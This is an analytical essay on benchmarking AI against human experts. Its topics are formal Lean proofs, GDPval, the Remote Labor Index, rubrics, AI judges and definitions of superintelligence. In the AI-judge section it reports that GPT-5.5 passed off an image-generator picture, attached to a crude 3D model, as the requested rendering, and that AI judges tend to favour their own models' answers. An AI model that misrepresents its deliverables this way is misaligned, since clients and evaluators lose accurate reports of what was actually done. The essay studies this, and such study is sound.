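Unsolved problems avoid this ceiling, because no human has scored full marks on them. FrontierMath Erdős, released by Epoch AI in September 2026, has 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still open in August. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. An AI has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, so the test needs no answer key.

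When companies announce mathematical discoveries by AI, nobody outside the company knows how many problems the AI failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Their test addresses this by giving every model one attempt at every problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3 per cent, and that four other models solved none. Astra solved three more in less systematic attempts, some with larger budgets. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

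No person had solved any of these problems when the test began, so even a score of 3 per cent means that Astra did something no person had managed. This doesn't show that Astra is a better mathematician than the best humans, because some problems may be unsolved only because few people tried them. Bloom says many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only simple changes to known methods, so he mostly chose problems that mathematicians had studied for decades.

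The conditions also differ too much for a direct comparison. Mathematicians had decades and Astra had 72 hours, but Astra could use their published work, including an offline library of 476,000 papers. A fairer test would give mathematicians and AI systems the same new problems and count how many each group solves in a year. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved a combined 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs.

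Lean settles whether a proof is valid. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. Someone also has to check that the problem is really unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found existing solutions in the literature.

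Requiring proofs in Lean can also understate an AI's mathematical ability. One OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite. An AI might find the right argument but use up its budget before finishing the Lean version.

The First Proof project avoids the translation by using human referees. Its problems came from mathematicians who had solved them but not published the solutions. In the second round, 30 experts reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems without knowing who had written them, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The referees considered novelty and clarity as well as correctness, and experts can disagree about those two even when they all accept the proof.

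## Judging work that has no agreed scale

Most professional work, unlike a proof, has no part that every competent judge must accept. A legal memo can be accurate, cautious, clear, short and useful, but making it more cautious usually makes it longer. A partner at the firm may want it to list every exception in case the client sues, while the client may only want to know whether to sign. Both are competent judges, but they could rank two versions in opposite orders.

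For other work, the best evidence comes late. A business plan may take five years to succeed or fail, and a good one can fail because of a recession. Scientists often learn that a paper mattered only after others have built on it. A novel has no such test unless we count its sales or its reputation in fifty years, and a novel that sells well may not be admired by then.

Exact scores don't always help in judging performance. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. The total payoff grows as long as they continue, but the player who stops gets the larger share. The player with the last turn earns more by stopping, so the other player should stop one turn earlier, and so on back to the first move. In experiments with long versions of the game, most people continue at first and earn more than they would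 by stopping immediately. A program that followed the textbook reasoning would therefore earn less than ordinary people do with each other. For this reason, Ismail's definition of superhuman AGI also requires that human experts not judge its strategy to be below average.

### Three memos, three judges

Suppose a shopkeeper asks whether she can leave her lease early, and three lawyers reply:

- **A.** "Not before June 2028, under clause 12."
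- **B.** "Not before June 2028. Clause 12 lets you leave only on that date, and only after six months' written notice, so send it by December 2027."
- **C.** "Ask the landlord to release you now, and offer him a new tenant and three months' rent."

One judge prefers brevity and ranks the three answers A, C, B. Another wants the legal detail and ranks them B, A, C. The third wants advice the shopkeeper can act on today and ranks them C, B, A.

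Two of the three judges prefer memo A to C, two prefer C to B, and two prefer B to A. The majority's preferences form a circle, so no ranking of the memos fits them, even though each judge is consistent. This is Condorcet's paradox. If each judge picked one of the six possible orders at random, a circle would appear about 6 per cent of the time. Real judges usually agree more than they would by chance, but a larger set of memos gives more chances for a circle.

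An AI that wrote memo B would beat a lawyer who wrote memo A and lose to one who wrote memo C. Its result depends on which competent lawyer the tester happened to hire, and a tester who collected only one human reply per task would never see this.

### Blind comparison in 44 occupations

When there is no agreed scale, the usual method is blind pairwise comparison, in which a judge picks the better of two pieces of work without knowing who or what made them. OpenAI used this method in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, it includes the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages, 44 in all, from lawyers and nurses to rental clerks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, based on work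 they had done. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's own finished work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quotation as a spreadsheet. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and each went through about five rounds of human review.

OpenAI recruited further experts to grade work on 220 of the tasks, five tasks from each occupation. The graders saw the request and the reference files, and ranked the unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The main result is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the grader considered the AI's work at least as good as the human's. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, at 47.6 per cent.

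If we count each task as one verdict, the 95 per cent margin of error at a rate near 50 per cent is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 220),

or about 6.6 percentage points either way. The range for Claude Opus 4.1 is therefore about 41 to 54 per cent. Having nine verdicts on each task narrows this a little, because the graders' mistakes partly cancel out. But they are still verdicts on the same 220 tasks. Treating all 1,980 as independent would give a margin of 2.2 points, which is much too small.

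Equal quality doesn't correspond to 50 per cent, because ties count in the AI's favour. If a share t of comparisons are ties, two equally good workers each have a win-or-tie rate of

(1 + t) ÷ 2.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that one version of GPT-5.2 won 50 per cent of its comparisons, tied 21 per cent and lost 29 per cent. If the score is the share of wins plus ties, a system with that many ties must score 60.5 per cent to win as often as it loses. GPT-5.2 scored 71 per cent, but a system with the same share of ties and a score of 55 per cent would have lost more often than it won.

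By April 2026 the leading models were well past parity. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives win-or-tie rates of 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, 83.0 per cent for GPT-5.4, 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If these scores come from the same 220 tasks, the margin of error is about 5 points, so the order of the first three is uncertain. GPT-5.5 Pro, a costlier version of GPT-5.5, scored 82.3 per cent. OpenAI runs the test, and its own model came first, though producing a rate of 85 per cent would take a lot of favouritism.

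### When the graders disagree

Two experts who graded the same piece of GDPval work agreed 71 per cent of the time. If one called a tie and the other picked a winner, that counted as half an agreement. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so 71 per cent is only moderate agreement.

One explanation is that graders make mistakes. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, ties never happen, and each grader finds the right answer with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

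p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71,

which makes p about 82 per cent. Mistakes of this kind pull scores towards 50 per cent. A system whose work was always better would win only 82 per cent of comparisons, and one whose work was always worse would still win 18 per cent. The real effect is smaller at the extremes, because the experts agreed more often about weak models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. A majority vote of three such graders would be right about 92 per cent of the time, provided that they make their mistakes independently.

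The other explanation is that the graders want different things, like the judges of the three memos. If so, many comparisons have no right answer, and asking more graders only measures how divided the profession is. The 71 per cent figure fits both explanations, and both are probably partly true.

The win-or-tie rate also counts all losses equally, although a professional who occasionally made catastrophic mistakes would lose her job even if her average work was good. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-rate tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In 23 per cent of these ratings, the expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's. The most common verdict was that the work was usable but weaker than the human's. About 29 per cent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and roughly 3 per cent were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

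Judging also takes up much of the time that AI saves. If an expert tries the AI first and redoes the work when it isn't good enough, the expected time per task is

M + R + (1 − w) × H,

where M is the AI's working time, R is the time to review its work, w is its win rate and H is the time the expert needs to do the task alone. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the experts. But reviewing took 109 minutes on average and doing the task took 404, so with GPT-5's win rate of 39 per cent the expert finished only 1.12 times as fast.

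### Would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has a stricter standard. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the job they had commissioned. The index contains 240 projects, most bought from Upwork freelancers who had already done the work. They include product design, animation, architecture, audio and data analysis. Each comes with the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Half took the professional 11.5 hours or less, but some took over 100, which raises the average to 29 hours. The average price was $633.

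Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether the AI succeeded. It succeeds if its work meets the brief as well as the professional's did and the imagined client would accept it. The share of projects on which it succeeds is the "automation rate". At launch the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent. Evaluators marked 46 per cent of all the AI deliverables as poor quality, 36 per cent as incomplete and 18 per cent as having corrupted files. In one failed project, the AI delivered an eight-second video when the client had wanted eight minutes.

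The evaluators rejected nearly every project, so their 94.4 per cent agreement rate is not necessarily better than GDPval's 71 per cent. Two evaluators who each accepted 3 per cent of projects at random would also agree about 94 per cent of the time. The real evaluators' agreement when comparing two AI deliverables is more informative. They could prefer either one or neither, and they agreed 57 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. They picked opposite winners only 6 per cent of the time.

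The client is also imaginary. Evaluators spent about 11 minutes on each project and had no money at stake. A real client might ask for changes instead of rejecting the work, or accept a bad floor plan because she can't tell it's bad. Acceptance therefore measures whether work is good enough for a particular buyer, but is a poor guide to which of two acceptable pieces is better.

Scores on the RLI have risen since the launch. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 per cent for Fable 5, a difference well within the margin of error of nearly 5 points. Part of the improvement may come from better test conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one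 hour per project, while the newer ones had up to 24 hours and a second agent that criticized their work until it approved the work or the budget ran out.

### 85 per cent on one test, 6 on the other

GPT-5.5 took both tests, so its two scores can't reflect a difference between models.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Images, video, audio, 3D models |
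| Origin of the tasks | Written by professionals for the test | Mostly sold to real clients earlier |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What graders decide | Whether the AI's work is better, as good or worse | Whether it is as good and a client would accept it |
| GPT-5.5's score | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The Center for AI Safety found that success on RLI projects didn't fall as the human working time rose, and if anything rose slightly. That counts against the obvious explanation, which Brand and Burnham mention, that the projects are longer. Models still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finished some long coding jobs in minutes.

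The kind of work probably matters more. An agent can reread a report it has written, but to check an animated advertisement it has to watch the result and notice errors such as a hand passing through a ladder. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents that couldn't check and correct their own visual or interactive work. The agents' software may have made this worse, since they used free programs such as GIMP where a professional might use Photoshop.

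Acceptance is also a strict standard, because a client may reject a whole project for one bad component. A grader comparing two reports can still prefer the AI's despite a flaw, especially if the human's has flaws too. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of professional workflows, lists results by both kinds of standard. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has an average score of 77.4 per cent but passes only 45.9 per cent of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passes slightly more tasks than GPT-6 Astra but has a lower average score, so their ranking also depends on the standard.

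On both tests, someone has already worked out what the client wants and supplied the necessary files. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42 per cent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which makes finding the information part of the task. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance task in which the model must search about 2,000 files on a company takeover. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 per cent of the tasks and that every model scored zero in law.

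GDPx covers office work as well as science and engineering, so difficulty with pictures and sound can't explain scores this low. But every model scored zero in law, which raises the question of how human lawyers would score under the same marking. The firms that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI companies, so they benefit when the models appear to need more of it. SemiAnalysis itself thinks safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra, though mainly in fields other than law.

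GPT-5.5 may thus be better than professionals at writing a report that someone else has fully specified and still be nearly useless for a freelance animation job. GDPval can help a company judge whether it can delegate more of its paperwork, but a company that commissions design work should expect results closer to those of the RLI.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of things that good work should contain or avoid, with points for each. It replaces one big judgement with many small ones. For Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, 182 professionals in law and finance wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each of 1,100 questions. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so an answer that includes harmful advice loses points.

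A rubric fixes the weights in advance, so it can never rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Suppose each of the three memos gets 2 points for coming first on a quality, 1 for second and 0 for last. With equal weights for brevity, legal detail and practical help, every memo gets 3 points. B wins with 5 if legal detail counts double, A wins if brevity does, and C wins if practical help does. Whoever writes the rubric therefore determines the winner, but usually sets the weights before seeing the work, which makes it harder to favour a particular system.

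Rubrics suit work whose essential contents an expert can list, such as a memo on whether a data breach falls under European privacy law. They are much worse for judging a logo. Mazeika and colleagues tried writing a rubric for each RLI project, but found that work could satisfy every item and still be below professional standard, especially in design. An answer can also gain points by mentioning everything that might match a criterion, unless the rubric deducts points for irrelevant or wrong additions.

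A rubric score alone isn't evidence that a model is above or below human level. GPT-5 Pro scored 0.39 out of 1 on Scale AI's harder finance questions, but a good analyst who had never seen the rubric would miss some criteria too. To find out how many, a tester has to give analysts the same questions and mark their answers in the same way.

### AI as the judge

Human experts are slow and expensive, so testers often use an AI model as the judge. This can work well on small questions. Scale AI's judge agreed with experts about individual criteria 80.2 per cent of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79.6 per cent of the time.

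Whole pieces of work are harder to judge. Patwardhan and colleagues built a judge from GPT-5 that agreed with GDPval's human graders 66 per cent of the time, while the graders agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. The judge agreed with them less about the work of OpenAI's stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the judge couldn't grade them reliably, such as tasks that involved sounds other than speech.

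The Center for AI Safety had a more serious problem with its judge for the RLI. It adjusted the judge so that its acceptance rate for four older models roughly matched the human evaluators' 3.3 per cent. The judge then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators had accepted 6.25 and 8.33 per cent respectively. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the humans did, so it was useful for comparing models, but its scores would have badly exaggerated how often AI matched a professional.

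In one case, a client wanted a photorealistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator together with a crude, untextured model. To discover the deception, a judge has to open the 3D file and compare it with the picture. An AI that can't use the software well enough to do the job probably can't check the work either.

A scale can also lose its human reference point. The firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge compares models with each other. Infobae reports that in September 2026 the firm switched the scale's anchor from a human professional to an AI model. Higher scores on such a scale show that newer models beat older ones, but not how they compare with human professionals.

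### Counting results instead of opinions

Testers can judge some work by its effects rather than by anyone's opinion of its quality. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, scored persuasion by its effect on the people who heard it. The AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

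Measuring donations makes "superhuman" almost as clear for persuasion as it is for chess, but only for that effect. The size of a donation doesn't show whether the arguments were honest or whether the donors would still be happy with their decision a month later. A charity that wants lifelong supporters would need to measure something else over a longer time.

Few kinds of work produce results quickly. Suppose an AI writes business plans, and 20 per cent of businesses succeed with an average plan and 30 per cent with an excellent one. A tester would need about 290 businesses in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, and would then have to wait years for the results, by which time the AI would be obsolete.

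Research has no agreed scale, so people usually judge it by reading it. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

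Few people could have understood those questions better than the authors, so their verdicts deserve more weight than a stranger's. But they had already answered the questions themselves and may have been hard to impress with a different approach. There were also only two cases, and if experts would accept half of such work, they would still reject both pieces a quarter of the time. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often AI research fails, but better evidence that doing the engineering isn't enough for good research.

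The persuasion result is a reason for caution about every method that relies on readers' judgment. If an AI can argue better than debate champions, its business plan may convince a panel because it is well written, not because the business is sound. The problem is worse when the work is beyond the judge's own ability. The business's results would eventually expose such a plan, but a blind comparison might not.

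### Length, polish and familiar style

GDPval's results by file type suggest that presentation strongly affected the grades. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real-world knowledge* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14 per cent of comparisons on plain text, but 46 per cent on PDFs and 48 per cent on PowerPoint slides. GPT-5 won 22 per cent on plain text and 36 per cent on spreadsheets. According to The Decoder, layout and visuals probably impressed the graders even when the content was no better.

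The Decoder's explanation is plausible, but the file types also involve different occupations and tasks. Good layout can also be part of quality, since a slide that nobody can read is a bad slide. In another experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly, avoid padding and look at each page as an image before submitting it, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Most of the instructions concerned formatting, so the result slightly supports The Decoder's explanation, although they also told GPT-5 to check that it had followed the request.

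Style can reveal the author as well. OpenAI removed model names from the files, but its own models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. A grader who recognized these habits was no longer judging blind and could favour or penalize the AI. Rewriting every piece in one house style would hide the author, but it would also erase differences in writing that the graders ought to judge.

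Length is a familiar problem in comparisons of chatbot answers, because judges often prefer the longer one. Testers can estimate this effect from many comparisons and remove it with a model such as

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = q + b × L.

A system's chance of winning a comparison can depend on how much longer its answer is, so a correction for length estimates how often it would win if the answers were equally long. For example, if the longer of two equally good answers wins 60 per cent of the time, a system that wins 55 per cent with answers that are always longer by that amount would win only about 45 per cent at equal length. This correction can unfairly penalize answers that are longer because they contain more of what the reader needs. Setting the same length limit for people and AI avoids having to estimate the effect of length.

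Other precautions depend on whether the judge is an AI or a person. An AI judge may favour whichever answer it reads first, so testers can show it each pair in both orders. Using judges from several developers reduces the advantage of any one model's style, but it won't correct a preference that all the judges share, such as one for confident prose and bullet points. Human graders need enough time to open the files and check the figures. Requiring them to write down their reasons, as both GDPval and the RLI do, also helps.

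Testers can also include work by a second human professional, unlabelled like the rest. If she wins or ties against the first professional 58 per cent of the time, an AI has to do the same to match people in her trade. On a test like the RLI, she would probably score below 100 per cent because evaluators would reject some professional work too, so an AI's 15.8 per cent should be compared with her score. If she loses mostly when her work is shorter or plainer, this comparison between humans also reveals a bias in the judges.

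## Deciding what counts as better than the best humans

Comparing an AI's work with a second professional's can show whether the AI matches people in that profession. Calling the AI superhuman also requires deciding how far it must surpass the best of them and finding judges who can recognize work better than their own.

### How big the lead must be

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, distinguishes two levels. A "top-human-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, must do almost every kind of cognitive work at least as well as the leading people in each field, but despite its name it need not surpass them. A superintelligence must be ahead of the best humans by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional.

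"Twice as much" needs a unit. If the median surgeon has complications in 4 per cent of operations and the best surgeon in 2 per cent, doubling that gap would put a superintelligent surgeon at minus 2 per cent. The AI Futures Project uses standard deviations instead. It asks what percentile p of the human population the AI would reach, then finds how far above the median a normal (bell-shaped) curve puts that percentile. If s is that distance, a superintelligence needs

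s(AI) − s(best human) = 2 × (s(best human) − s(median)).

The median is at zero, so the AI must be three times as far above it as the best human is. If the best human is one in 1,000, or 3.1 standard deviations above the median, the AI must be 9.3 above it. On a normal curve, only about one person in a hundred billion billion is that far up, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. The project therefore uses an imagined population of unlimited size, drawn from the same source as real people, such as the people of parallel Earths. Nobody can observe such a percentile, so anyone applying the definition has to guess how human ability would be distributed beyond the best person alive.

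The requirement also depends on the size of the profession. If the best human is one in a million, the AI must be 14.3 standard deviations above the median instead of 9.3. To avoid this, the AI Futures Project defines the median professional as the median of everyone who took the SAT, if they had all trained for the job.

Both levels also have a test based on jobs. A TED-AI must be able to fully automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It only has to do a tenth of these jobs at a time, but it must be able to do any tenth with half the country's AI computing power. A superintelligence must do the same 95 per cent at the higher quality. Employers could in principle check whether an AI passes the first test, but the second still depends on the unobservable gap.

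Other definitions compare AI with groups of people. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines full AGI as matching or beating top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as far surpassing humanity's collective expertise. A system can surpass that expertise in generality, quality, speed or some other way, so one whose work was no better than the experts' might qualify by being much faster.

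Genewein and colleagues are more specific. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it should need at most about a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, the group would do 200,000 years of work and the machine would have about one year to beat it. The experts can organise themselves however they like, and may leave the whole job to their best member. Genewein and colleagues use a large group so that they don't have to decide whether an AI system is an individual or an organisation, which is hard to say when one system may consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

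The definitions can therefore disagree about the same system:

| System | AI Futures Project | Keep the Future Human | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equals the best expert in every field, at human speed | Not superintelligent | Not superintelligent | Between AGI and superintelligence |
| The same, but 100 times as fast | Not superintelligent | Superintelligent if speed alone is enough | Superintelligent only if enough copies together beat a whole field |
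| Three times as far above the median as the best human, but worse than 20,000 experts together | Superintelligent | Not superintelligent | Not superintelligent |

Beating a group of experts is much harder than beating its best member on some tasks, but only a little harder on others. If an expert has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having a certain idea in any year, she will almost certainly never have it, but 200,000 years of work by such experts has an 86 per cent chance of producing it. In fast chess, 20,000 advisers would add little to the best player's performance.

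Genewein and colleagues fix the year at 2010 because people with unlimited technology could win at anything by first building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. In 2010, nobody could have done that within ten years. However, their wording limits only what the people may use. An AI built in 2026 can read everything published since 2010, and might solve a problem because a human published the missing idea in 2018. The AI would then get credit for some human progress.

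### When people have nothing to add

Genewein and colleagues also consider a test they call "human obsolescence". A system passes if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans helping it. The test avoids choosing a year, because the people can use the best tools available, including the AI itself.

Chess players have been trying something like this since 1998, when Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which each could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers on both sides they drew 3–3. Players call a team of people and computers a centaur. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were weaker at chess than the grandmasters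 but very good at choosing which positions to examine and which program to trust.

The LessWrong wiki's history of computer chess dates the end of this human contribution to about 2016. It is hard to confirm that people add nothing at all, because measuring a centaur's score against the same program to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 games if every game has a winner. Draws reduce that number, but they also hide differences between players, since most games between nearly perfect players end in a draw even if one side understands the position better.

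Outside chess, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, with over 300 measured effects. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' g (measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. If results follow a normal curve, the average combination would be at about the 41st percentile of results from the better partner alone.

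Where people were better than the AI, combining the two improved on the people alone, but where the AI was better, adding people made the results worse. This pattern isn't visible in the average, but it matters more for the obsolescence test. Goh and colleagues published a later example in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2024, a trial in which fifty doctors worked on written diagnostic cases. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

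None of this makes GPT-4 a superintelligence. Most of these experiments show what people do with an unfamiliar tool, not the best they could do with it. A well-organized group would learn to let the AI work alone when it did better, so the group would rarely make the results worse. The test also means little for a single task, since a person's help doesn't improve a pocket calculator's long division.

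Genewein and colleagues reject the obsolescence test for two reasons. It could set a much higher standard than their own definition, because people might use AI to extend their abilities far into the superintelligent range and so still contribute. It also encourages the mistaken belief that people would no longer be needed. Even if people couldn't improve the AI's reasoning, they would still have to direct it towards results they find worthwhile. For example, an AI architect can't work out from first principles whether a family would prefer a bigger kitchen or a bigger garden.

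The second reason is more about the test's name than the test itself. A tester could let a person set the goal in both conditions, then measure whether further human help improved the result. The first reason is stronger, because a system could be far better than any research field of 2010 and still fail the test.

A mathematical result shows how hard it can be to separate a model's contribution from a person's. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". That suggests he was adding little by the end, but it doesn't show whether Claude would have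 found the proof without him. To find out, someone would have to give Claude a comparable problem with and without a mathematician's help.

### When a weaker judge can check the work

Some work is much easier to check than to produce, so a judge can confirm an answer that they could never have found. For example, finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 may mean trying 23 primes by hand, but anyone can confirm 83 × 97 with one multiplication.

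Formal proofs are the best example. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes them as proofs that someone has checked exhaustively, usually with a computer, down to the basic rules of logic. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson offered a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were only 99 per cent sure of it. Hales then turned to formal proof and organized a computer check, which took until 2014.

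Mathematicians now mostly use Lean, a programming language for proofs. A large part of Lean translates a proof's code into very simple steps, and a small part, the kernel, checks each step. Checking the steps doesn't require understanding why the proof works, just as an auditor can check a company's sums without knowing its business.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. Eight days before its release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explained how to interpret such proofs, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Xataka's summary, Buzzard says a checker should ask whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

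The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof passed on all four. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, and two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that using several checkers helps because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

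This is very strong evidence that the proof is correct, although Alpöge himself says he released it before mastering the surrounding mathematics.

### What outsiders have confirmed in OpenAI's manuscripts

The evidence is much more uneven for the mathematics that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The release contained 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

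OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others.

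By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean formalization, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). But a paper's Lean code can be valid and still prove something else. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Buzzard's finding that, for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard notes that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. On 12 November he wrote that nobody had yet systematically tested the release.

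Experts have examined some individual results more closely:

- **The quasi-Riemann hypothesis.** This weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis restricts where a certain function can equal zero. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists had unpacked the proof within two weeks. To their surprise, it needed no new concepts, only hidden connections between old ones.
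- **The Unique Games Conjecture.** This concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. The proof has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote a day after the release that apparently no human had understood just about any of the new proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving this conjecture for years, found much of the paper unclear.

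Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal verification. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious. So outsiders have good reason to accept particular results, but not yet the release as a whole.

Two other OpenAI proofs show what can still go wrong when Lean accepts the code. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, so the paper may describe a different proof that nobody has formally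 checked.

In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists accepted it on 10 November after checking that the Lean code corresponded to the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did "not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version, which was still secret. They could still confirm the result because the Lean code was available. OpenAI had chosen the physicists, but it published the code, so others can check the proof.

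Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether it contains a useful idea or whether anyone could learn from it. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the October manuscripts as AI slop because of how they were written. Lean's checks can therefore support the claim that an AI is better than the best mathematicians at finding proofs, but human readers also have to judge its work before anyone can claim that it is better at mathematics.

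### When checking is as hard as producing

A city government asks two advisers for memos on how to bring down rents. One recommends building near railway stations, and the other recommends a tax on empty homes. To judge which memo is better, an official has to predict how builders, landlords and tenants would respond, which is most of what the advisers had to do. If one adviser is an AI that understands housing far better than anyone in the government, the official may see no difference between the memos, and the AI will appear to be only human-level.

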